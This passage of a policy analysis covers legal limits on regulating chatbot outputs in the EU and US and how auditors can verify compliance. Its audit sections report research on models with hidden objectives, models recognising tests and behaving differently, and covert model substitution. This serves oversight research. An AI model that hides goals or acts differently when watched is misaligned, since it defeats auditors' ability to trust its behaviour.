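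| Layer | Who controls it | Where they are | Main European penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Perhaps a few dozen developers of large models | Mostly the United States and China | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Fine-tuning | The same developers, and thousands of people who adapt open-weight models | Anywhere | The same, but only for those who count as model providers |
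| System prompt and output filters | Every business that runs a chatbot or image generator | Often near their customers, though they need not be | Up to 3% or €15 million for missing labels, and 7% or €35 million under the nudification ban |
| Deployer terms and use | Business customers and private users | Anywhere | Fines for businesses, and damages or criminal penalties for individuals |

Where the table gives two figures, the higher one is the limit. Very large platforms and search engines also face fines of up to 6 per cent of turnover under the Digital Services Act.

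Developers are easier to supervise than users, but they can afford years of litigation, whereas a local newspaper would probably pay a fine. Most of the largest developers are also outside Europe, and when the European Union fined an American technology company, the US government joined the company's side in court.

### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, describes this as the first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act. X had sold blue checkmarks that misled users about whether accounts were genuine, kept an inadequate public record of its advertisements, and obstructed researchers' access to public data. None of these breaches depended on whether a post or a reply from Grok was lawful.

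In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for correcting the last two problems. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) lists a better search tool for advertisements, faster decisions on researchers' applications, and free access to public data. X has six months to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit. The board of national regulators had advised that the plan as a whole was insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points. Counting the two-year investigation, X will have had about three years to fix some fairly simple transparency failures.

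X and Elon Musk have asked the European Union's General Court to annul the decision. On 24 September 2026 the US government applied to intervene on their side. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the case is the first challenge to enforcement of the Act to reach that court. The department argues that the Commission is regulating American companies outside its jurisdiction. The Commission had also held the companies and Musk liable together as a single economic unit. The department objects that this disregarded the "corporate veil", the principle that a company's owners are generally not liable for what the company does.

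The second argument could affect every AI company that operates through subsidiaries. Under the 6 per cent limit, a fine of €120 million is lawful only if the provider's worldwide turnover was at least €2 billion. If the provider were a subsidiary with a turnover of €200 million, the limit would be €12 million. A victory for X here would encourage companies to run their chatbots through small subsidiaries. The Commission can reply that European competition law has long treated companies under common control as one undertaking, though extending that principle to a private individual is more contentious.

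*EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said the Union has a "sovereign right" to regulate to protect Europeans. Even if the Commission wins, it now has to consider Washington's reaction before fining another American company.

The Commission is still enforcing the Act. On 3 December 2026 it preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, some of which used AI to impersonate public figures. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises both Meta's risk assessments and its precautions. This case is closer to the four sample duties than the fine on X is, because it concerns harm from false content. But the Commission opened the proceedings in April 2024, and Meta can still contest the finding. The investigation of Grok's sexualised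 images, which Vergnolle calls a critical test of the Act, has not produced a decision either.

### The AI Office's first requests

The Commission's AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists them by article: the office can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrections (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). A Commission spokesman said in September that the office could also restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary", according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

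So far, the office's publicly reported actions have been requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Providers of the most powerful models had to answer additional questions about systemic risk. Mätzler's firm, which represents model providers, had found the office very cooperative before the requests. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives a slightly later date and reports that more than 30 companies received requests about safety, security and copyright.

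The EU AI Office also sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. None of the reported requests concerned defamation, political slant or sexual images, so they are evidence that the office can get companies' attention, but not that it can control what their chatbots say.

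The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is about one person for each company that received a request. The office has set up channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models. The newspaper could use the channel for businesses if its supplier failed to document the model properly.

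National authorities enforce many of the duties on deployers, and they have been slower to prepare. The deadline for telling the Commission which authority would be the single point of contact for market supervision was August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight of the Union's 27 member states had done so. For now, Europe is better equipped to supervise a large developer than the many businesses that use its models, although several of the speech duties fall on those businesses.

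### Training data under the First Amendment

Even when a government can reach a company, it may not be allowed to tell the company what its chatbot should say. In the United States, the main limit is the First Amendment, which restricts governments, not private companies, so OpenAI may ban political jokes from ChatGPT, but Congress would have great difficulty ordering it to do so.

American courts apply stricter tests to some laws than to others, and the choice of test often decides the case. Most laws that single out speech because of its content face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Laws that restrict commercial speech often face intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial interest and a reasonable fit between the law and its purpose. A law that doesn't affect speech or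 another fundamental right usually needs only a rational basis.

The Supreme Court decision most relevant to training data is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Pharmacies were selling records of which drugs each doctor prescribed, and drug companies used them to tailor their sales pitches. Vermont banned the sale and use of these records for marketing without the doctor's consent, but allowed other uses, such as research. The Court held that the law burdened protected expression based on its content and speaker. It therefore applied heightened scrutiny, which the law failed. The Court saw a strong argument that the records were themselves speech, but did not have to decide this.

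A developer could use *Sorrell* to challenge an American version of China's data standard. A rule that barred lawful political text from training data would restrict the use of information based on its content. The state could reply that training is a mechanical process and that nobody reads the corpus as a message. No Supreme Court decision settles this, but a rule against unlawful material, such as child sexual abuse images, would be much easier to defend because the First Amendment doesn't protect that material.

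Disclosure requirements are easier to defend. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data covering at least 12 topics, including the data's sources or owners, whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information, and how the developer cleaned it. xAI sued, arguing that the law compels speech and forces it to reveal trade secrets (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

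In March 2026 Jesus Bernal, a federal judge in California, refused to suspend the law while the case continues. xAI had argued that California was targeting its models' data to influence their viewpoints. Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this and held that the law probably regulates only commercial speech, because it gives customers information they can use to choose between products. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning.

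Bernal then had to choose between two tests, each named after a Supreme Court case. *Zauderer*, the easier test for a state to meet, lets it require factual, uncontroversial information about a product unless the duty is unjustified or unduly burdensome. *Central Hudson*, the usual test for commercial speech, applies intermediate scrutiny. Bernal thought the law might well satisfy *Zauderer* but applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning under *Central Hudson*, but not the likelihood it needed for an injunction. The ruling does not settle whether AB 2013 is constitutional, and later evidence could show that such general summaries are of little use to customers.

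xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, quotes its claim that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom". California replied that the law covers "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes a brief from a free-speech centre at Columbia University, supports a relaxed test for laws that give people accurate information about commercial products. The court heard the appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports. Lawfare points out that the court's choice of test may affect other AI transparency laws as well.

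### Training choices and published rules

A company's choices in fine-tuning look more like editing. The closest precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social networks could moderate posts. Texas, for example, barred them from removing posts based on viewpoint. The Supreme Court set aside both lower courts' judgments because those courts had not considered the full range of services the laws covered. It sent the cases back without striking down either law.

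To guide the lower courts, a majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own content rules, and that a state may not interfere with this merely to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. Three justices who agreed with the outcome considered this part of the opinion non-binding. The majority did not decide whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour and applies no content standards. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it tells an AI tool to remove hateful content and relies on the tool to determine what is hateful.

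By analogy with *Moody*, a company that writes principles for its chatbot and rewards replies that follow them is also applying content standards. Any of the three draft neutrality rules for fine-tuning would then be very vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, because each would replace the company's standards with the state's idea of balance. The analogy is weaker for a slant that nobody at the company chose. A company with detailed published principles may therefore have a stronger constitutional claim than one that trains its model carelessly.

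*Moody* also doesn't establish that the model file is speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that researchers write but not a model's weights. They rely on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about encryption software, in which judges treated source code as a way for programmers to exchange ideas but did not extend this to machine-readable code. Weights are even harder for people to read than machine-readable code. But *Bernstein* is not binding, and Mark and Scher accept that the question is unsettled. They also expect courts to let the government license the release of dangerous models if the procedure has adequate safeguards. A licence that depended on the political views in a model's output would be much harder to defend.

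Laws that make companies publish their behaviour rules may unconstitutionally compel speech. California's AB 587 required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that these reports probably compelled non-commercial speech, because companies had to give their opinions on controversial subjects, and that the requirement probably failed strict scrutiny. A law that made every chatbot company explain how it handles contested political questions could fail for the same reason. A requirement to publish the system prompt verbatim might be easier to defend, since the company would not have to adopt the state's categories, but no court has settled this.

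### Outputs in court

The first prominent ruling on whether a chatbot's replies are speech came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in May 2025. A mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with its chatbots, died by suicide. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the replies.

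Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. But Conway also held that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. Conway decided only that the company had not yet shown that the output was speech, although the ruling is often cited as holding that AI output is not speech. The parties settled in January 2026, leaving open whether the output was speech.

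Courts have been much more protective of people who publish AI-made political content. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a satirist who had parodied a Kamala Harris campaign video challenged two California laws, and other plaintiffs joined the case. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label certain election deepfakes. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that Judge John Mendez ruled against it in August 2025. He based the ruling on Section 230, which gives platforms immunity for other people's content, rather than on the First Amendment. Later that month, he held that AB 2839, which applied to people who distributed deceptive election content, violated the First Amendment.

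An earlier ruling in the same case shows how a required label can restrict speech. AB 2839 allowed labeled parody, but the label's text had to be at least as large as the largest other text in the video. On Kohls's video, the label would have filled the screen.

In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, a satirical website and a Hawaii resident challenged the state's Act 191. The Act banned people from recklessly distributing "materially deceptive media" in disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people voted, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) explains. On 30 January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park held the Act unconstitutional and permanently blocked its enforcement. Park found that it "discriminates based on content and speaker" and restricts protected political speech, according to The Washington Times (2026).

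Hawaii's law on "deceptive" political media let publishers avoid liability by adding a disclaimer. Particle.news' *Federal Judge Strikes Down Hawaii Law Targeting 'Deceptive' Political Media* reports that Judge Park treated the disclaimer as compelled speech that would change the message. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, considers the ruling an important victory for satire over an overly broad law.

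These election cases mainly concern the last layer, because they protect people who choose to publish something. They give less support to a company that objects to adding a hidden, machine-readable mark to every file, since the mark doesn't interrupt the satire. An American law would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge if it required the generator's maker to mark files than if it required a visible label on a campaign's satire.

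### Whose speech is it?

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, who favour constitutional protection for AI output, set out several possible grounds for it in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). One is that the output is indirectly the company's speech. An AI company selects data and trains a model to give the answers the company considers best, much as a newspaper publisher hires reporters and sets rules for them. They concede that this argument may prove too much, since companies make many business decisions that affect what they say. The argument is also hard to apply when a reply surprises the people who built the model.

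Their critics focus on that surprise. Lawrence Lessig argues that text should not count as its creators' speech if an algorithm produced the substance and nobody in any meaningful sense programmed it in advance. Dan Burk compares AI output to shapes in clouds, which people can find meaningful although nobody meant anything by them. Volokh and colleagues reply that developers design models to produce text people understand, whereas nobody designs clouds. This reply is persuasive about a chatbot's general manner and trained opinions, but less so when the chatbot invents a bribery conviction despite the developer's efforts to prevent such inventions.

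Volokh and colleagues think users' right to receive information is the strongest ground for protecting AI output. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, not on any rights of the foreign governments that sent it. Similarly, readers may value Aristotle's work even though he is dead and has no constitutional rights. On this view, a state could not stop a chatbot from criticising the government merely because the chatbot has no rights.

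Karl Mannheim and Jeffery Atik would limit the right to receive speech to communications from humans. Lessig points to *Bluman v. FEC*, which upheld a ban on campaign spending by certain foreigners even though American voters might have wanted to hear from them. Volokh and colleagues answer that special rules apply to foreigners' participation in elections. Their argument is stronger, because censoring political information harms the reader, whoever or whatever composed it.

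Users also have a right to speak, which covers the tools they use to do it. Several appeals courts have protected people who film police in public, because the recordings help them speak later. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft a leaflet has a similar claim, even if the chatbot's first draft is no one's speech.

The theories lead to different answers for the four sample duties.

| Duty | Output as the company's speech | Output as something users have a right to receive | Output as no one's speech |
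|---|---|---|---|
| No sexual images without consent | The state needs narrow wording and a compelling reason, which privacy can supply | Much the same, though a ban is harder to justify if the user keeps the image private | A rational reason is enough |
| Liability for false statements about a person | An official must prove that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the risk | Readers gain little from falsehoods, but strict liability could cost them true answers | The state could impose strict liability |
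| Political neutrality | Almost certainly invalid | Probably invalid, because officials would control what readers can learn | Valid in principle |
| Labels on AI-made content | Valid if factual and unobtrusive, but doubtful on satire | Easiest to defend, because readers gain information | Valid for the company, but a user who publishes the content can still object |

The image ban is fairly safe from a free-expression challenge under every theory. The supreme courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota have upheld laws against publishing real intimate images without consent, and the privacy argument should largely apply to realistic fakes too. A ban on generating images goes further, because it also covers images that no one but the user ever sees.

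The choice of theory matters most to the councillor in a defamation claim. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If the ordinary rule applies to a chatbot, the newspaper can argue that no employee had seen the accusation, and the councillor might have to show that the newspaper ignored repeated warnings. If the output is no one's speech, a state could treat the accusation as a product defect and make the newspaper pay without proof of fault. But the newspaper might argue that a sentence nobody said cannot be defamatory, so a legislature would be wise to create the liability by statute.

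A general neutrality duty is vulnerable to challenge under both theories that protect output. Supporters could cite the Supreme Court's 1969 decision in *Red Lion*, which let the government require broadcasters to present both sides of public issues, partly for the sake of listeners. But Volokh and colleagues note that the Court has resisted extending its special broadcasting rules to newer technologies. The federal neutrality memo avoids some of this difficulty because it covers only what the government buys.

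### The federal order against state laws

States have passed most of the American laws on AI outputs, and the federal government has tried to restrain them. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It objected in particular to state laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs". Its main example was Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which it said might force models to produce false results to avoid treating groups differently.

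The order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the attorney general did so in January 2026. It told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, including any that violate the First Amendment by compelling disclosures, and to withhold some broadband funding from states that have them. It also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.

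An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override a state law, and so can an agency if Congress has given it the power. A court can strike down a state law that conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. A policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission would not bind courts the way a statute does. A company that challenged a state law would have to show a real conflict, for instance that it could not obey the state without deceiving its customers. That would be difficult if the company could openly tell customers how state law had affected its AI system's answers.

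AB 2013 helps show the order's practical effect because it compels the kind of disclosure the order criticises. Three months after the order, Bernal applied ordinary First Amendment tests and left the law in force. The order may still discourage states that depend on federal funding, and the task force gives companies a powerful ally.

The objection about truthful outputs would mostly not apply to three of the sample duties. Defamation law covers false statements, a fake intimate image does not record anything that happened, and a label adds to the output without changing it. The objection applies more strongly to a state neutrality duty, because a rule requiring equally favourable answers about an honest politician and a convicted one would require a model to mislead.

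### Proportionality in Europe

European courts also protect free expression, but they usually weigh it against other rights and do not start from a strong presumption against laws that restrict speech based on its content. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas". Because this wording covers readers as well as speakers, a European court has less need to decide whether a chatbot is a speaker.

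A government may restrict this freedom if the restriction has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim such as protecting someone's reputation, and is "necessary in a democratic society". The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights sets a similar test. Courts ask whether a measure can achieve its aim, whether a milder one would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the burden. Privacy and reputation are also rights under the Convention, so the councillor's claim doesn't start out weaker than the newspaper's.

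This approach leaves much more room for a neutrality duty. In *NIT v. Moldova* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the withdrawal of a television channel's licence after repeated breaches of rules on political balance in its news. The Court gave weight to television's influence and to the procedural safeguards. A government could argue that a chatbot used by millions has comparable influence. But people choose their own questions, so the Court might not treat a chatbot as a broadcaster. It would certainly want evidence that the regulator was independent of the governing party.

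The EU's Court of Justice has also considered how precise a filter must be. In 2022 it rejected Poland's challenge to a copyright rule that effectively required large platforms to scan uploads. The Court upheld the rule because it included safeguards for lawful content, but warned that a filter that could not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful material would be incompatible with freedom of expression. In an earlier case about insults to an Austrian politician on Facebook, the Court allowed national judges to order the removal of equivalent statements as well as identical ones, as long as the platform did not have to assess the differences itself.

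Suppose a court ordered the newspaper to stop its chatbot from mentioning the councillor at all. The order would achieve its aim, but it would probably fail the test of necessity, because the court could instead forbid only the false claim about a conviction. That narrower order would be harder to obey, because the chatbot can phrase the claim in countless ways and the newspaper's software would have to recognise them all. If the newspaper made reasonable efforts and the software still missed a few, a large penalty might be disproportionate. But the newspaper could not be sure of that until a court had weighed the facts, so it might block the councillor's name anyway.

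## Whether an outsider can check compliance at each layer

A court can judge whether the newspaper made reasonable efforts only if someone can establish what its chatbot did and why. The companies involved hold almost all the evidence. An outsider can question the chatbot and read whatever its makers publish, but anything more has to come from the companies, voluntarily or under a legal order.

| Layer | Main evidence | Who holds it | What an auditor could conclude |
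|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The corpus, lists of sources, filtering records | The model's developer | How common a type of material is, or whether a particular name appears |
| Fine-tuning | Examples, instructions to raters, reward scores, saved versions of the model | Whoever did the training | What the company tried to teach, but not what the model learned |
| System prompt | The text that reached the model, with dated changes | The operator of the service | What the instructions were, but not whether the model followed them |
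| Output classifier | Scores, thresholds, blocked and delivered replies | The operator of the service | How often the filter blocked lawful replies or missed unlawful ones |
| Deployer terms | Complaints, warnings, suspensions, appeals | Whoever wrote the terms | How the company treated the breaches it noticed |

A full search of the training data could answer a narrow question, such as whether any page links the councillor to bribery. A random sample, like those China's standard requires, shows only roughly how common a type of material is. Companies publish little that would help an outsider do either check. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a December 2025 index, gives OpenAI a score of zero for disclosing how it acquired its data. The company had named only broad categories, such as public web pages and information from partners.

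Federal agencies may request system prompts from vendors under M-26-04. An auditor who reads a system prompt needs the complete text that the model received, and Grok's published prompt in July 2025 may not have been complete.

Classifier logs are more useful, provided they include the replies that got through. Suppose the newspaper's filter blocks 200 of the chatbot's 20,000 daily replies. An auditor could read all 200 and work out how many were lawful. Any unlawful replies the filter missed are among the other 19,800. If five of those defame someone, an auditor who reads 500 at random has about a 12 per cent chance of finding any, and would still need to know that the accusation was false.

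Enforcement records are the hardest to interpret. Ten suspensions in a year could mean that customers behave well or that nobody is watching them. An auditor could learn more by breaking the rules from a test account and seeing whether the company reacts.

### What 3,000 clean answers prove

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 3,000 questions and gets no unlawful replies. If the true rate of unlawful replies were 0.1 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The auditor can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is about 3 divided by the number of questions. But a rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean 100,000 unlawful replies in every 100 million. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the auditor would need 3 million replies, none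 of them unlawful, and reading them at one a minute would take 50,000 hours.

Much smaller samples are enough for common failures. If an image generator leaves out the required label once in every hundred images, a test of 300 images has a 95 per cent chance of finding the failure. Tests would also quickly expose a generator that undresses people whenever someone asks, as Grok did.

Random sampling, however, can easily miss a falsehood about one person. Suppose 200 of a chatbot's next 100 million replies concern the councillor, and half of them repeat the bribery story. An auditor who drew 3,000 replies at random would have a 0.3 per cent chance of seeing the accusation, although the chatbot would make it 100 times. An auditor who asked about the councillor by name would almost certainly find it within ten questions. But checking a million people this way would take 10 million questions,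 so regulators looking for defamation would do better to start from complaints.

The rule of three also assumes that the test questions are a random sample of real use, which they seldom are. Auditors tend to write short, direct questions, while real users upload documents, continue one conversation for hours and invent ways around refusals. Users' habits also change. An audit of Grok in November 2025 would have been little guide to January 2026, because the image-editing feature behind the scandal arrived in between. The company's conversation records would give a better sample, but they are full of private information, so an auditor might have to read them on the company's premises with names removed.

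### What access to the inside adds

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that querying a model from outside reveals too little for a rigorous audit. With the weights, auditors can search much more efficiently for inputs that defeat the safeguards, and can fine-tune the model to find abilities that its training has hidden rather than removed. Documentation and training data help them trace a failure to its cause.

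An experiment at Anthropic supports this. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to exploit errors in the reward models that developers use in training. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth could only send the model questions, and failed. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of having the weights from that of having the data. For a neutrality duty, the data might well be more useful, since a reward that favoured one party would be visible in the scores.

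Outsiders can answer some questions only with access to staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, is mainly concerned with companies losing control of their AI systems, but the point applies equally to speech. For example, testing the newspaper's chatbot would not reveal that nobody reads the complaints inbox.

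### Models that recognise a test

An audit based on behaviour assumes that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Given one from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the first as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group and 50 per cent for guessing. Both models and people were worse at spotting tests in ordinary chat than in tasks where the model acted as an agent, which is somewhat reassuring for audits of speech in chat.

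Models also say unprompted that they suspect they are being tested. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13 per cent of conversations with an automated auditor. In one test of whether it would flatter a user's political opinions, the model replied that it thought it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal features associated with recognising tests, misbehaviour increased in some cases. According to Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo gave no formal assessment of that model because the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo doubted its preliminary results meant much.

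Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of an auditor's questions as tests and answers all of those lawfully. Only 600 of the 3,000 lawful answers are then evidence about ordinary use, and the upper limit on the rate of unlawful answers rises from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. In practice the auditor doesn't know what share of the questions the model recognised, so cannot make this correction.

The problem probably matters least for defamation, because a model whose parameters link the councillor to bribery is likely to make the same mistake whether or not it detects a test. It matters more for neutrality, because a set of matching questions about rival parties looks very much like a test, and a model could easily produce answers with a more careful tone. Auditors can reduce the risk by replaying real conversations or, if they have the weights, by repeating the test with the model's test detection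 suppressed.

### Proving which model, prompt and data a company used

A company can also recognise an auditor and send the auditor's questions to a more careful model. Less deliberate substitutions also happen. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared replies from commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with replies from the weights Meta had published, and found detectable differences in 11 of 31 cases. An outsider can use their method, but only with a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and the results don't show whether a difference comes from a harmless technical shortcut or a deception.

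Cryptography offers stronger evidence. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a method in which a provider commits to a model by publishing a digital fingerprint of its weights, then proves, without revealing the weights, that this model produced each reply. Earlier methods took thousands of times as much computation as running the model. Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, takes about 72 times as much, or about 94 times under the heaviest load tested, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Checking the proof for one request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds.

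No company would prove every reply at that price, but it wouldn't have to. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes checking random samples from records that a company has already committed to and cannot alter. If the newspaper's supplier proved one reply in every thousand, its computing costs would rise by roughly 7 to 9 per cent. A supplier producing 20,000 replies a day would prove 20 of them, and within 15 days a checker would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it if it used another model for 1 per cent of replies.

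FlashProve is not ready to be used as legal evidence. Pogorelec notes that the team used a proof assistant to verify the protocol's main properties, but that the team does not guarantee the paper, the verified protocol and the running code all match. The team has tested the system on only one model, Llama 4 Maverick. Some processors can instead sign a record of the software they have loaded, which takes less computation. The checker then has to trust the hardware, and in 2025 researchers extracted signing keys from chips of this kind.

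Besides proving which model it ran, a provider would have to commit to its system prompt and prove that each reply started from it. A statistical test is closer to practical use. In *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (2025), Roman Levin and colleagues found that even small changes to a prompt alter the pattern of a model's replies enough to detect. An auditor with the same model could run it with the published prompt and compare its replies with those from the live service. The test would suit a neutrality duty, though a mismatch would not reveal what the hidden prompt contained.

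Compliance is hardest to verify for training data. Michael Duan and colleagues reported in 2024 that tests for whether a model had trained on a given text mostly did little better than guessing. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud (2023) proposed that developers hand over their data, code and saved versions of the model, so that a verifier could rerun parts of the training and compare results. But a verifier who reran 1 per cent of the training would have only about a 1 per cent chance of rerunning a single falsified stretch. Cryptographic proofs of training have so far handled only limited fine-tuning of models far smaller than the leading ones. A law on training data would therefore have to rely mainly on inspections, whistleblowers and penalties for false statements.

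### Audits and data access under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires very large services to pay for yearly audits of their own compliance. The auditing firm must not have sold them other services in the previous 12 months. Its verdict can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. The first reports, which appeared in late 2024, gave outsiders far more detail about internal procedures than companies had previously published. But some auditors declined to reach conclusions on duties that the Commission was already investigating, and these were often the most important ones.

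Daphne Keller, a specialist in platform law at Stanford, objected in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024) that audits give companies reason to turn judgments about speech into standard procedures, much as banks do with suspicious payments, because auditors need things they can count and trace. A chatbot company could pass such an audit by documenting that it reviewed every complaint within a week, even if its decisions were poor. Civil society groups complained in 2025 that the first risk assessments contained little data on whether companies' precautions worked.

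What an audit covers can matter more than how well it is done. X's reports left out Grok, and Vergnolle found that they treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of users' ages and minors' access to the platform. An auditor who checked only the age and access controls could confirm that they all worked without learning that Grok was making sexualised images of children.

The Act also gives researchers access to data, so they can investigate questions the company would rather avoid. Since 2023 they have been entitled to public data from the largest services. Companies resisted, and the Commission fined X partly for obstructing this access. Access to internal data started only in October 2025. Researchers must apply to a national regulator, which vets them, and their project must concern systemic risks or measures against those risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch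 is using this route to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by drawing readers away from news sites.

From January 2027 the same rules will cover ChatGPT. The right to public data will help less than it does with a social network, because most conversations with a chatbot are private. Vetted researchers could request more useful data, such as how often the service refuses questions about each party's candidates. They probably could not request data to investigate one false statement about one councillor, because that is not a systemic risk.

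### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Evaluators are meant to examine this material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic started with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire.

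| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | What each agreed assessment needs, such as training data, source code and saved versions of models |
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| What staff say | Anthropic encourages staff to talk as they would to colleagues | Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
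| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

The Anthropic terms come largely from Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), which adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out its protocols, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's terms. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something its staff said, Apollo can report the refusal.

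Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz agrees, though he praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI did this voluntarily. He thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

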